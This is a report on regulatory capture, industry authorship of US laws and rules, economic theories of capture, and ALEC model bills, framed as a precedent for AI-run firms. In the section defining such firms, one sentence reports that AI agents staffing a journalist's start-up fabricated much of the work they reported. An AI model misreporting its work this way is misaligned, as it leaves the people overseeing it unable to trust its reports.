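# Industry-written law and regulatory capture as a precedent for AI-run firms

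## What regulatory capture is, and where industry text enters the law

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry deliberately and repeatedly turns the law, or its enforcement, away from the public interest and towards the industry's own interests. The idea took shape in the United States in the mid-twentieth century, when political scientists began to ask whether the federal railroad commission had come to serve the railroads. Its best-known version is the economist George Stigler's 1971 claim that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and have it run for their benefit. People have since used the term for many things, including weak rules, officials who leave for company jobs, and bills written by lobbyists.

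This report uses the separate term "industry authorship" for cases where a firm or its representatives write text that a legislature or agency then proposes or adopts. This often happens in American lawmaking, and charities, unions and law professors write such text too. To judge whether the public loses by it, we also need to know at what stages outsiders can introduce text and who can still change it afterwards.

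### From an idea to a statute

Anyone may draft a federal bill, but only a member of Congress may introduce it (Congressional Research Service, *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution*, 2023). The simplest way for an outside author to get a bill introduced is to give a finished draft to a member's office and hope that the member adopts it. Sitaraman, a former senior counsel to a senator, writes in *The Origins of Legislation* (2015) that this practice is frequent, but that examples seldom become public because members do not like to admit that an interest group wrote their bill.

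It is hard to say how often industry text enters the law. Bressman and Gluck surveyed 137 congressional drafters for *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*. On Sitaraman's reading of the results, staff traced 34 percent of first drafts to outside groups and policy experts, and another 25 percent to the White House and the agencies. These figures are impressions, and "outside groups" includes both banks and patients' charities. Still, they fit what Nourse and Schacter heard in interviews with people around the Senate Judiciary Committee, who said that laws are mostly written by staffers, lobbyists and professional drafters rather than elected members.

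The draft then usually goes to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel (the Senate has its own), whose attorneys turn a policy into statutory language. Members are not required to use the office, but nearly all do. It had about 50 attorneys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel* (2014). The office does not serve the public directly, so a lobbyist's text reaches it only through a member or a committee. The attorneys will fix the text's cross-references and definitions. The office's charter requires them to stay impartial on policy and to keep what members tell them confidential, so they will not judge whether the text is a good idea or reveal where it came from.

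Agencies also help draft bills. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies government procedure, agency staff send Congress suggested wording and marked-up bills. In a survey of agency rule-writers that Sitaraman cites, 78 percent said that their agency "always" or "often" gives such help. A company that has already won over the agency may therefore get its wording into a bill without lobbying Congress directly.

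The sponsor signs the finished text and drops it in the "hopper", a box at the clerk's desk, or emails it. House rules require a statement of the constitutional authority for the bill, but not the name of whoever wrote it. A member may choose to acknowledge an outside request by adding the words "by request" after the sponsor's name. Once the bill has a number and the Speaker has referred it to a committee, even the sponsor needs an amendment to correct even a small error.

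Industry text can next enter a bill through amendments. In committee, members hold hearings and rewrite the bill line by line, and lobbyists supply replacement clauses to whichever members will offer them. Some committees that draft across party lines circulate a text before introduction and invite comments, so those suggestions are at least made openly. Most measures that pass the House come up under "suspension of the rules", a procedure that limits debate and amendment and needs a two-thirds vote, so their wording is largely settled before they reach the floor. The House and Senate must then pass identical text, and when they disagree, their negotiators can write new language late in the process. The president can sign or veto the result but cannot edit it.

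State legislatures follow much the same order, and there groups such as the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) offer members ready-made model bills.

### From a statute to a rule

A statute often sets a goal and leaves the detail to an agency. For example, Congress may tell a regulator to keep a product "reasonably safe", and the regulator must then decide how hot the casing may get. Agency staff write a proposed rule. If the rule is significant, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office, usually reviews its costs and benefits. In a process called notice and comment, the agency publishes the proposal, takes written comments from anyone, considers them and issues a final rule with its reasons. Those harmed by the rule can then sue, and a court can strike it down if the agency went beyond the statute or reasoned badly.

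Outside text can enter a rule well before the public sees the proposal. Any interested person may petition an agency for a rule and attach a draft, and companies meet agency staff while the proposal is being written. During the comment period, a trade association can submit substitute paragraphs, and it can make its case again to OIRA. In court, a judge may adopt the reading of a statute from a company's brief, and that reading then binds the agency.

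Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, count notice and comment, cost-benefit review at OIRA and review by the courts among the defences against capture. The stages that let an industry introduce its wording also let other people see it and object. But Dickinson (2026), who wants fewer technology-specific laws, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that rulemaking has become so slow and legally risky that agencies increasingly issue guidance documents instead. Guidance generally needs no comment period, so wording that an industry suggests for it may go unopposed.

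### The test for capture

The route shows how industry wording gets into law, and leaves open whether anything has gone wrong. For that, the most careful standard comes from Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Under their test, anyone who alleges capture has to

1. set out a defensible account of the public interest in the matter, specific enough that a critic could show it to be mistaken;
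2. show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. show that the industry intended the shift and acted to get it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

People who allege capture tend to skip the last step. Carpenter and Moss cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would in time come round to the railroads' view. The letter shows only that one interested lawyer expected the railroads to capture the commission, but scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that they did. Showing that an industry gained is not enough either, because every regulation moves money from some people to others and so always has winners. In 1927 federal radio regulators refused to widen the broadcast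 band, which suited the existing stations, and later writers treated this as a classic case of capture. Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the record and found essentially no evidence of improper pressure. They also found that listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

People disagree about the first step, which is defining the public interest. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts in early 2024 what AI regulation ought to achieve, and 17 interviews produced 14 different goals. Most of those experts did not think that industry had captured US AI policy at that point, though many disliked how much influence it had. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests taking the public interest from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld, then asking whether an agency has departed from them. That works tolerably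 well for an agency's rule, but it is circular for a statute that the industry wrote, because the statute's purpose is the industry's own. Anyone who thinks that a company captured a legislature therefore has to argue for a view of the public interest that doesn't come from the statute.

*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review in The New Rambler, calls the test exceptionally demanding and doubts that any case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss largely accept this. They expect to miss some real captures, but think false alarms are the more common error. Their nearest candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business until Congress abolished it, and even there they find industry intent hard to prove. *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, in The Regulatory Review, also asks whether one softened rule or one skipped inspection is enough to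 count as capture, and finds no agreed standard for deciding. It will therefore be far easier to show that an industry wrote a law and gained from it than to show capture, and evidence of the first should not be treated as proof of capture.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence makes a regulation worse but the public is still better off with it than with no regulation. They call it strong when the damage is so great that the public would do better to drop the regulation or replace it wholesale. Moss and Carpenter put this in a line of algebra. Let B be a regulation's benefits, K its costs, C the loss due to capture, and η the smallest net benefit that would make the regulation worth having. Without capture it is worth having if B − K ≥ η. Capture is strong once

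B − K − C < η,

which is to say once C exceeds B − K − η. Take a regulation with benefits of $100 million and costs of $60 million, and set η at zero. Capture that wastes $15 million is weak, and leaves $25 million of net good. Capture that wastes $55 million is strong, because the public is now $15 million worse off than with no regulation.

This distinction helps in choosing a remedy. Stigler and his followers tended to treat any capture as a reason to deregulate, but weak capture calls for repairing the regulation. In what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, firms have got the rules loosened or left unenforced, so deregulation may give them the rest of what they wanted.

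### Authorship without capture, and the reverse

A company can support a bill by sending a letter of endorsement, which leaves the text unchanged. It can also propose wording, such as a changed definition or an added exemption, and a legislator or agency decides whether to accept it. A company that writes the whole draft goes further, because it chooses the definitions and defaults that everyone else will then argue from. None of these actions establishes capture, which is an effect on policy, and a firm could capture a regulator without writing any text.

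People outside industry also write bills. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Nonprofits Can Write Legislation* recommends that advocacy groups do so, arguing that their own experts can frame a bill better than busy legislative staff. Sitaraman's examples of privately written bills include one on fashion design that a Harvard law professor reportedly helped write, based on her own article.

Industry sometimes drafts legislation openly with the government. Under a 1992 law, drug manufacturers pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. Every few years, the agency and the industry agree on fee levels, performance targets and legislative language before Congress considers renewing the law. For the 2012 renewal, the agency posted the draft agreement on its website in September 2011, and the health secretary sent the language to Congress in January 2012. Calling this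 capture would require showing that the public got a worse deal than it should have and that the companies caused it, even if one dislikes a regulator bargaining with the firms that pay it.

Suppose that makers of electric-bicycle batteries, worried about fires, have their trade association write a safety standard, and an agency adopts it word for word. Fires fall by half. Any competent maker, large or small, can pass the required safety test for a few dollars a battery, and nobody can point to a better rule. The industry intentionally wrote the whole standard, but the claim of capture fails at the second step because policy has moved towards the public interest. If the safety test had needed a machine that only the two largest makers could afford, the conclusion might be different.

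Suppose that agency staff write every line of a rule on household water filters, after open hearings. The rule prescribes a laboratory method on which one company holds the patent. Rivals must pay for a licence or leave the market, and the water is no cleaner than a free method would have made it. The public loses and one firm gains, although nobody in the industry wrote any of the rule. If the staff chose the method because it was the only one they knew, and the company never approached them, they made a mistake and the company was lucky. If the company had spent two years steering them towards its method while withholding its own data about the free one, that would show action and intent. Even then, Carpenter and Moss require that policy go the industry's way "consistently or repeatedly", so it would take a second and third rule of the same kind to establish capture.

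### What an AI-run firm is

The companies discussed so far have been groups of people with a purpose. An AI-run firm is a company in which AI systems make most operating and strategic decisions, whether or not people own it or sit on its board. Companies can hand over control gradually. In many, software advises the managers who make the decisions. Some may go further and let a system settle routine matters, such as prices and stock, while a person approves anything large. A company starts to be AI-run when the system also chooses the strategy, and people keep the shares, a veto or the manual work. The extreme case is a company with no human employees, which BCG's *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals* calls an "AI-only firm" and treats as still largely a concept.

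In 2026 the nearest real cases are small. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs, which put an AI-operated vending machine in the office of the AI developer Anthropic, had moved on to AI-run stores and cafes within about a year. Andon Labs itself has a human chief executive. Yuki Capital, a small holding company for websites and software products, named Anthropic's model Claude as its chief executive in January 2026. According to an online account called *The Experiment*, Claude works under a three-tier authority matrix and has yet to earn the right to operate autonomously. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* notes that earlier "AI CEOs" at the game company NetDragon and the spirits maker Dictador were decision-support tools, and that people kept the major decisions. Delegation went badly wrong when the journalist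 Evan Ratliff staffed a start-up with AI agents and kept himself as the only human decision-maker. Dataconomy's *A reporter let AI agents run a fake company and chaos followed* (2025) recounts that the agents made up much of the work they reported. No large regulated company is known to meet the definition of an AI-run firm, and no AI-run firm of any size is known to have captured a regulator.

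## Why small industries can defeat large publics

Economists developed their theory of capture around companies run by people. They wanted to explain why democracies often pass rules that cost millions of voters money and enrich a handful of firms, when majority voting should defeat such rules.

### Two dollars each

The usual answer comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule would move $100 million a year from 50 million consumers to five firms, so that each consumer loses $2 and each firm gains $20 million. Suppose also that a serious campaign for or against the rule costs $5 million.

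If the consumers could act as one person, they would immediately spend the $5 million, which comes to ten cents each. But nobody decides for all of them. A consumer who sends in her ten cents adds one part in 50 million to the fund, and if the campaign succeeds she saves her $2 whether she paid or not. Even reading about the rule would take time worth more than $2 to her, so she and every other consumer sensibly do nothing.

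The firms face the same temptation, since each would like the other four to pay. But five firms can easily see who has paid, and even if the others paid nothing, any one of them could fund the whole campaign and still come out $15 million ahead. If the $100 million were split among 5,000 small firms instead, each would gain only $20,000. None of them would pay for the campaign alone, and the industry would have a milder version of the consumers' problem.

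In this example the two sides have the same total amount at stake, and the firms win because each firm has more at stake than each member of the public. Big groups do sometimes organise, and Olson thought they managed it by selling members something besides lobbying. A motorists' club, for instance, can sell breakdown cover and spend some of the fees on lobbying. His argument leaves out people who act from anger or principle, and they matter a good deal.

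Dickinson applies the same reasoning to technology law, where he expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to restrain them.

### Regulation as something industries buy

Olson explained which groups organise, and George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, asked what those groups would want from the state. According to ProMarket (2022), his theory grew out of a study of electric utilities with Claire Friedland, in which they found no evidence that regulation had lowered consumers' prices. Chicago Booth recounts that Stigler at first thought regulation was mostly ineffective, because customers and capital could move elsewhere, but changed his mind as more studies came in. If regulation had effects but did not benefit consumers, it might be benefiting someone else.

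Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, treated regulation as a good with a demand and a supply. The demand comes from industries, because the state can do things that no company can, such as taking money by taxation and forbidding people to trade. He listed four benefits that an industry may seek:

- **A subsidy.** US airlines had received $1.5 billion in "air mail" payments by 1968, some of it for flights that carried no mail.
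- **Control over entry.** The Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.
- **Power over related products.** Butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread.
- **Fixed prices.** Even an industry that has shut out newcomers may want the state to stop its own members from undercutting one another.

Cash is the most obvious of these, but Stigler expected a powerful industry to prefer control over entry, because a subsidy attracts new firms that want a share of it. He estimated that quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, and that the refiners would have been just as happy with half that amount, $2.5 billion, in cash if they could have kept new firms from sharing it.

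Stigler's most striking example was trucking. From 1935, a company that wanted to carry freight between states generally needed permission from the Interstate Commerce Commission. Stigler reports about 80,000 new applications between 1944 and 1966. Over the same years, the number of carriers fell from about 21,000 to 16,000, although the industry was growing fast. Existing carriers merged or closed, and too few new ones were allowed in to replace them.

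Politicians supply the regulation in exchange for votes and resources, such as campaign contributions, a businessman's time as a fund-raiser, or jobs for party workers. Voters are badly placed to object. A traveller can choose between the train and the plane for each trip, but she cannot vote separately on airline subsidies. Every few years she picks a representative who decides hundreds of matters on her behalf, and she has little reason to study any of them. If the representative refuses favours to ten large industries, all ten have a reason to fund his opponent, while the voters he protected have barely noticed.

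Stigler thought there were limits to what an industry could get. A larger industry asks for more, which provokes more opposition, and a very small one usually can't afford the campaign. He also expected voters to do better if information became easier for them to get.

Industries that win regulation also get less from it than they would from a private cartel. When the government shared out the oil quotas, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily use of oil and the largest got 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Official procedure also costs money. Stigler cites a study that found federal review added 5 to 6 percent to the price of natural gas sold across state lines.

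Economists had long criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railroads. Stigler thought this made as little sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He expected the criticism to achieve nothing as long as the commissioners' political support came from the railroads.

### Trucks, barbers and veterinarians

Stigler tested the theory on truck weight limits and occupational licensing. By the early 1930s every state limited how much a truck could weigh, and the railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. The railroads' influence was plain in Texas and Louisiana. There, a truck that served only one railroad station could carry 14,000 pounds, while one that served two or more, and so competed with the trains, could carry only 7,000, even though the same load would wear out the road equally in either case.

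Stigler then ran a regression across all 48 states, leaving out Texas and Louisiana for six-wheel trucks because he lacked the data to make their limits comparable. The regression estimates how much the weight limit changes with each of three factors while the other two stay fixed. Farmers wanted heavy trucks, so he counted the trucks on farms. Railroads feared trucks less where freight travelled a long way, so he used the average length of a rail haul. The public wanted to protect its roads, so he included the share of highways with a good surface. The table converts his results into pounds. The t-value is the estimate divided by its standard error, and economists usually want a value of about 2 or more before they rule out chance.

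| Difference between states | Effect on limit for four-wheel trucks (48 states) | Effect on limit for six-wheel trucks (46 states) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more farm trucks per 1,000 farm workers | +3,360 lb (t = 3.99) | +4,370 lb (t = 2.01) |
| 100 more miles in the average rail haul | +2,870 lb (t = 2.77) | +7,880 lb (t = 2.97) |
| 10 percentage points more good road | +2,640 lb (t above 3) | +2,530 lb (t = 1.15) |
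| Share of variation explained | 50 percent | 24 percent |

Every effect runs in the direction Stigler expected. He wrote that all three factors were statistically significant, but road quality falls well short of significance for the six-wheel trucks. The railroad result matters most to his theory, but it has another possible explanation. The states with the longest hauls included Wyoming, Arizona and Nevada, which are large and thinly populated, and legislators there may have had their own reasons to allow heavy trucks, which the regression doesn't control for. Road quality, which reflects the public's interest in its roads, also had some effect, at least for the smaller trucks, so legislators didn't listen only to the industries.

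The licensing test covered eleven occupations, from physicians to embalmers. For each, Stigler asked whether states first required licenses earlier where the occupation was larger and more concentrated in cities. He counted nine of his 22 estimates as significant, all in the expected direction, though two of the nine have t-values below 2. Size and urban concentration together explained a third of the variation in licensing dates for veterinarians and less than 1 percent for embalmers.

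When he pooled the occupations, concentration in cities clearly mattered (t = 4.00) and the size of the occupation did not (t = 0.59). This fits Olson's theory better than one based on counting votes, since barbers in the same city can organise easily however many of them there are. But people in cities also hire strangers more often than villagers do, so a legislature that only wanted to protect patients from bad dentists might well license dentists earlier in an urban state.

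Stigler also found that the licensed professions earned an average of $8,741 a year in 1960, against $5,768 for the unlicensed ones. He took high incomes as a sign that an occupation had more to gain from political action. He assumed that the high incomes came before licensing, but licensing may equally have caused them.

Stigler himself called his licensing results "not robust" and his data crude. An essay in ProMarket is harsher, objecting that he used the most basic regressions without checking whether other reasonable methods gave the same answer, and that two brief case studies do not amount to a survey of regulation. His claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule" goes far beyond the two cases he studied, truck weight limits and occupational licensing, and its influence owes more to his argument than to his statistics.

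### How much the industry gets

Stigler's paper can leave the impression that one group buys the regulator outright. Sam Peltzman, his colleague at Chicago, corrected this in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his model a politician sets the price, p, that an industry may charge, and wants as much political support as possible. Support depends on the price, which consumers dislike, and on the industry's profit, π, which producers like. Peltzman writes it as M(p, π). The politician raises the price until

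M<sub>p</sub> + M<sub>π</sub> · (dπ/dp) = 0.

M<sub>p</sub> is the change in consumer support from a small price rise, so it is negative. M<sub>π</sub> is the support gained for each extra dollar of profit, and dπ/dp is the extra profit from the price rise. The politician stops raising the price when the support lost equals the support gained.

An industry will rarely get everything it wants. At the price a monopolist would choose, profit is at its peak, so a slightly lower price costs the industry almost nothing, while consumers still notice the saving. A politician who needs any support from consumers will therefore set the price below the monopoly level.

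A simplified case with numbers shows how far short. Let the quantity sold be q = 100 − p, and let each unit cost $20 to make. Profit is then (p − 20)(100 − p). Consumer surplus, the amount by which buyers value the product above what they pay for it, is (100 − p)²/2. Suppose the politician puts a weight a on profit and 1 − a on consumer surplus, and maximises the weighted sum. Setting its slope to zero gives

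a(120 − 2p) − (1 − a)(100 − p) = 0,

and therefore

p = (220a − 100) / (3a − 1).

| Weight on profit (a) | Price | Quantity | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $20 | 80 | $0 | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| 0.6 | $40 | 60 | $1,200 | $1,800 | $3,000 |
| 1.0 | $60 | 40 | $1,600 | $800 | $2,400 |

With equal weights, the price equals the cost, as it would under competition. If the industry's weight is below 0.5, the formula gives a price below cost, and the firms would leave. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 gives the industry three quarters of a monopolist's profit. If the politician ignores consumers altogether, the industry gains only another $400 and consumers lose another $1,000. In this example, a slight political advantage gives the industry most of the profit it would get from complete control. An industry with that advantage would still lose some arguments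 with its regulator, and an observer might take those defeats as proof that the regulator was independent.

In 1983 Gary Becker, also at Chicago, shifted the focus from the politician to the groups that pressure him. In his account, each group spends effort on politics, and the outcome depends on how effectively it does so compared with its rivals. (Later contest models of lobbying express this rivalry as a formula.) Becker's main addition was to consider the waste a favour creates. In the example above, raising the price from $20 to $21 gives the firms $79 and costs consumers $79.50, so only $0.50 is lost. Raising it from $59 to $60 gives the firms $1 and costs consumers $40.50, so $39.50 is lost. As the favour grows, the firms have less reason to push for more and the consumers have more reason to resist.

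Becker concluded that competition among groups tends to favour policies that waste less. It can also lead governments to correct market failures, because the people who gain from the correction can outbid those who lose. Becker's theory is more optimistic than Stigler's, but it relies on the losers pushing back. If 50 million people each lose $2, they have little reason to care whether the firms receive all of the money or half of it is wasted.

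### What a regulator can hide

Stigler, Peltzman and Becker say little about the agency that stands between politicians and firms. The French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole put it at the centre of *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, Congress relies on an agency to learn a firm's costs. The agency cannot invent evidence but can withhold it, and the firm can reward it for doing so.

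Suppose a water company can supply a city for $80 million a year if its pipes are good and $100 million if they are bad. Congress has to set the company's payment in advance. If the agency shows that the pipes are good, Congress pays $80 million. If the agency reports nothing, Congress pays $100 million, because a company with bad pipes could not survive on less. A company with good pipes therefore gains $20 million if the agency stays silent. The company can't safely give the officials cash, but it might offer them well-paid jobs later. If such indirect rewards are worth half as much to the officials as they cost the company, the most it can offer is worth $10 million to them.

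Congress can reward the officials for disclosure, at a cost of more than $10 million. It can also make silence less valuable. For example, it could repay the company's actual costs and let it keep only a quarter of any saving below $100 million. Silence would then be worth only $5 million to the company, and the most the company could offer would be worth $2.5 million to the officials. But the company would have little reason to save money. Economists call such a contract "low-powered", and Laffont and Tirole show that the threat of capture pushes Congress towards it. The public therefore pays something to guard against bribery even when nobody takes a bribe.

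In this model, consumer groups can also win over an agency, and Congress may respond by making a firm charge one price for all its products. But the two sides do not have equal power. *The politics of government decision-making*, the working-paper version, rejects the idea that regulation simply goes to whoever would pay most for it. A group has more power when it benefits from Congress's ignorance, because the agency does favors by withholding information. The company with good pipes wants the evidence hidden, but an official cannot help its customers that way because they want it published.

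An investigator who compared the final rule with the company's drafts would find no trace of this, because the agency's report is ordinary except that it omits one finding.

### Airlines and truckers lose their protection

Within a decade of Stigler's paper, Congress removed the protections he had used as his leading examples, deregulating the airlines in 1978 and most of interstate trucking in 1980. The economist Gordon Tullock had explained in 1978 why such reform was so difficult. Consumers would gain from trucking deregulation, but some truckers would lose, and people who expect to lose object loudly unless somebody compensates them. The trucking companies and the Teamsters, their drivers' union, did object loudly, but Congress passed the reform anyway.

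Noll (2016), in *The Economics and Politics of the Slowdown in Regulatory Reform*, gives much of the credit to economic research. The best-known history of the episode, by the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, agrees that industry had captured the agencies. According to McDonnell's summary in *What caused airline deregulation*, they argue that politicians used public hearings to call the regulators to account for blatant protectionism, economists supplied the analysis, and reformers such as Alfred Kahn took over the agencies. Owen, in *What Makes Reform Happen*, notes that regulators have to justify their decisions in terms of fairness and efficiency, so interested parties present their demands in those terms. This may have helped reform, because an industry that has to claim publicly that its protection serves consumers can be shown to be wrong.

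The theory's defenders have a good reply for the airlines. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares but not the number of flights, so airlines competed by serving better meals and flying more often, which left planes emptier. Their costs rose until the high fares brought in little profit, and by the late 1970s they had less reason to defend regulation. This also fits Becker's model, since the waste had grown and the benefit to airlines had shrunk. Trucking fits less well. Trucking companies were still paying large sums for one another's operating licences in the 1970s, which they would hardly have done if the licences no longer brought in money. Manufacturers and retailers did want cheaper freight, and they are better organised than households, so interest groups could still explain the reform. But it is much easier to identify the interests behind a reform after it has happened, and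 few people expected deregulation as late as 1975. *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (Peltzman, 1989) examines how well the theory explains these reforms.

Deregulation removed rules that had helped industries. The 1970s also brought many new rules on pollution, workplace safety and consumer products, despite opposition from many industries. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes Peltzman as saying that capture seems to fit truck regulation and occupational licensing. He says Stigler's claim that regulation "as a rule" benefits the industry does not easily cover "social regulation" such as these 1970s rules.

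In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their benefits and costs fall on a few people or on many. When a few gain and many pay, as with the five firms, he expected the industry to win, and called the result client politics. A clean-air law does the reverse, and Olson's argument implies that it should fail. Wilson observed that such laws sometimes pass because someone takes up the public's cause, which he called entrepreneurial politics. The entrepreneur may be a senator who wants a national reputation or a campaigner such as Ralph Nader, whose attacks on unsafe cars helped bring about the federal car-safety law of 1966. A scandal or disaster usually helps, because voters who would never spend an hour to save $2 will get angry about a car company that hired detectives to follow its critic, as General Motors did with Nader.

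Stigler's followers can answer, correctly, that some firms gain even from rules their industry opposes. A costly standard for new factories protects the owners of old ones, and a company that sells pollution filters wants strict limits. But if we count every industry victory as evidence for the theory, and explain every defeat by finding some other firm that gained, no result could count against it. Wilson's version is more useful because evidence could contradict it. It predicts that industry will do best on matters that are dull, technical and out of the news, and worse once someone has made a scandal of them. He also warned that the entrepreneur and the reporters eventually move on, while the industry keeps dealing with the agency every week.

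### Claiming capture and proving it

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter helped devise the three-part test because he thought scholars alleged capture too readily. His earlier paper *Protection without Capture* (2004) shows how an agency can look captured when it isn't. It models an agency, much like the Food and Drug Administration, that approves new products, learns as it goes and responds to public demand. The first company to offer a treatment for a disease tends to get a quicker decision than later ones, because patients with no treatment press the agency hardest. An outsider would see established companies waiting less than newcomers and suspect a deal, even though the agency had only been responding to patients.

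Much of Stigler's evidence is open to the same objection. We would expect urban states to license barbers early whether barbers wanted to shut out competitors or legislators wanted to protect customers. The Texas and Louisiana load limits are far stronger evidence, because it's hard to think of any public purpose for halving the load of a truck that serves a second railroad station.

One reply to Carpenter is that his standard is hardest to meet where capture is most complete. If Laffont and Tirole are right that firms pay for silence, evidence of intent will often be missing because somebody was paid to withhold it. Another reply is that people who design institutions don't need to prove individual cases. A legislature deciding whether to let officials take jobs in the industry they oversee needs to know whether that raises the risk of capture, not whether any particular official was bought.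 Neither reply helps someone who wants to say that a particular agency is captured, and Carpenter's standard seems right for that claim.

Researchers can also look for cases where the two explanations give different predictions. Randall Kroszner and Philip Strahan did this in *What Drives Deregulation?* (1999). They studied American states that had long limited banks' ability to open branches, which protected small local banks from larger rivals. The states dropped these limits at different times, mostly between the 1970s and the early 1990s. If legislators had acted only because they came to see that the limits were bad for the public, the strength of small local banks should not have affected the timing. Kroszner and Strahan found that states acted sooner where small banks were fewer and financially weaker, and where more small businesses depended on bank loans.

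## Model bills in US state legislatures

A model bill is a draft law that an outside group writes and legislators in many states introduce. Anyone can look up which states passed it. Kroszner and Strahan could test a theory of capture because many legislatures had answered the same question about bank branches at different times. Model bills allow a similar test, and researchers can also follow the industry's own wording.

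### How ALEC makes a bill

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) is the best-known supplier of model bills. Conservative activists and state legislators founded it in Chicago in 1973. ALEC reported having about 2,000 state legislators as members, roughly a third of the national total and most of them Republicans (Hertel-Fernandez 2014, *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*). Its members also included several hundred companies, along with conservative think tanks and foundations.

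Companies and donors provide almost all of the funding for the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). In 2019 ALEC's chief marketing officer, Bill Meierling, told the Center for Public Integrity and its partner newspapers that a company paid at least $12,000 a year to join and another $5,000 for a seat on a task force. A legislator paid $100 for a two-year membership. At that rate, 2,000 legislators would bring in about $100,000 a year, or 1 percent of ALEC's 2016 revenue of $10.3 million.

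A model bill begins in an ALEC task force, which covers one subject, such as energy or civil lawsuits. A legislator and an industry representative usually chair it together. The members debate a draft in private and then vote on it, and a company's vote counts as much as a legislator's. If the draft passes, it goes to ALEC's board, which consists entirely of legislators and can reject it. Member legislators then introduce the approved text in their own legislatures.

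Meierling cites the board's veto as a check on the companies and says that only legislators may propose ideas for bills. But a legislator who proposes an idea need not write the bill, and ALEC's policy director has said that most of the bills come from companies, attorneys and other outside sources. Although companies can't approve a model bill by themselves, they can block one. The New York Times, citing meeting minutes, reported that company members sometimes killed drafts that most of the legislators on a task force wanted.

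Each task force's bills tend to suit the companies that sit on it. Private prison firms sat on the criminal justice task force while it promoted longer mandatory sentences, and online education companies drafted bills that would require pupils to take online courses to graduate. Under Olson's theory, a group of several hundred companies should have trouble acting together, because each would want something different and leave the others to pay for it. Hertel-Fernandez thinks the task forces solve much of this problem, because a drug company can work on its own bill without satisfying the oil companies. Broader business associations often settle for positions too bland to offend any member.

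ALEC gives legislators much more than model bills. In the early 1990s it answered 100 to 200 research requests a month, often within hours. It also supplies expert witnesses, trains new members and holds annual meetings where corporate sponsors host legislators and their families. Tommy Thompson, later the governor of Wisconsin, recalled taking ideas home from these meetings, disguising them a little and declaring them his own.

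An asbestos bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) requires people with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, to claim money from compensation trusts before they sue a company. The Center for Public Integrity reports that this can take up to a year, and many patients die within a year of diagnosis. Jerry Sonnenberg, who introduced the bill in Colorado, let his experts explain it at the hearing. One was Mark Behrens, who co-chaired the ALEC task force behind the bill and whose law firm represents companies in asbestos cases. Behrens was also a paid consultant to an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, which Sonnenberg says he didn't know. Behrens, who testified in at least 13 states, says the bill spares innocent companies from paying for harm that others caused. Colorado rejected it twice, but 12 other states passed it.

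### Other suppliers

The nonpartisan Council of State Governments also distributes model bills, and legislators copy them more often than ALEC's. On the left, a law professor's project called ALICE began offering a library of bills in 2012 and later became the State Innovation Exchange. It had no legislators as members and far less money than ALEC. Hertel-Fernandez told the Center for Public Integrity that progressive groups had fallen behind because they hadn't invested in relationships with legislators.

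Some model bills come from a single industry, as technology companies' state privacy bills do. A trade group for car dealers wrote a bill that would let dealers sell used cars under a safety recall as long as they disclosed the recall somewhere in the sales papers. According to the National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills*, legislators had introduced it in 11 states, two of which had adopted it. One asbestos bill protected a single company, Crown Cork & Seal. Its sponsor in Michigan, who drafted his version with a lobbyist, said it had nothing to do with any passion of his: "Somebody targeted me, and I had to do it."

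### How researchers detect copying

Many groups keep their models private and sponsors seldom credit them, so researchers look for copies by comparing texts. Suppose an association of delivery companies circulates this clause:

> A local government may not prohibit or limit the use of a delivery robot on any public sidewalk.

The simplest method is to look for runs of words that appear in both the model bill and a state bill. Software usually reduces words to their stems first, so "robots" matches "robot".

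A small edit can split a long run of matching words in two, but text alignment allows a match to continue across a gap. The data scientist Joe Walsh used an alignment method called the Smith-Waterman algorithm in his Legislative Influence Detector. The algorithm adds points for matching words, subtracts points for mismatches and gaps, and finds the stretch with the highest total. In the table below, each matching word adds two points and each skipped word subtracts one.

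A third method, cosine similarity, ignores word order. If A<sub>i</sub> and B<sub>i</sub> are the number of times that word i appears in each text, then

similarity = ΣA<sub>i</sub>B<sub>i</sub> / (√ΣA<sub>i</sub>² × √ΣB<sub>i</sub>²).

The result is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common.

| Clause in the bill | Longest shared run | Alignment score | Cosine similarity |
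|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 18 words | 36 | 1.00 |
| "daytime" added before "use" | 9 words | 35 | 0.98 |
| "not" deleted | 13 words | 33 | 0.97 |
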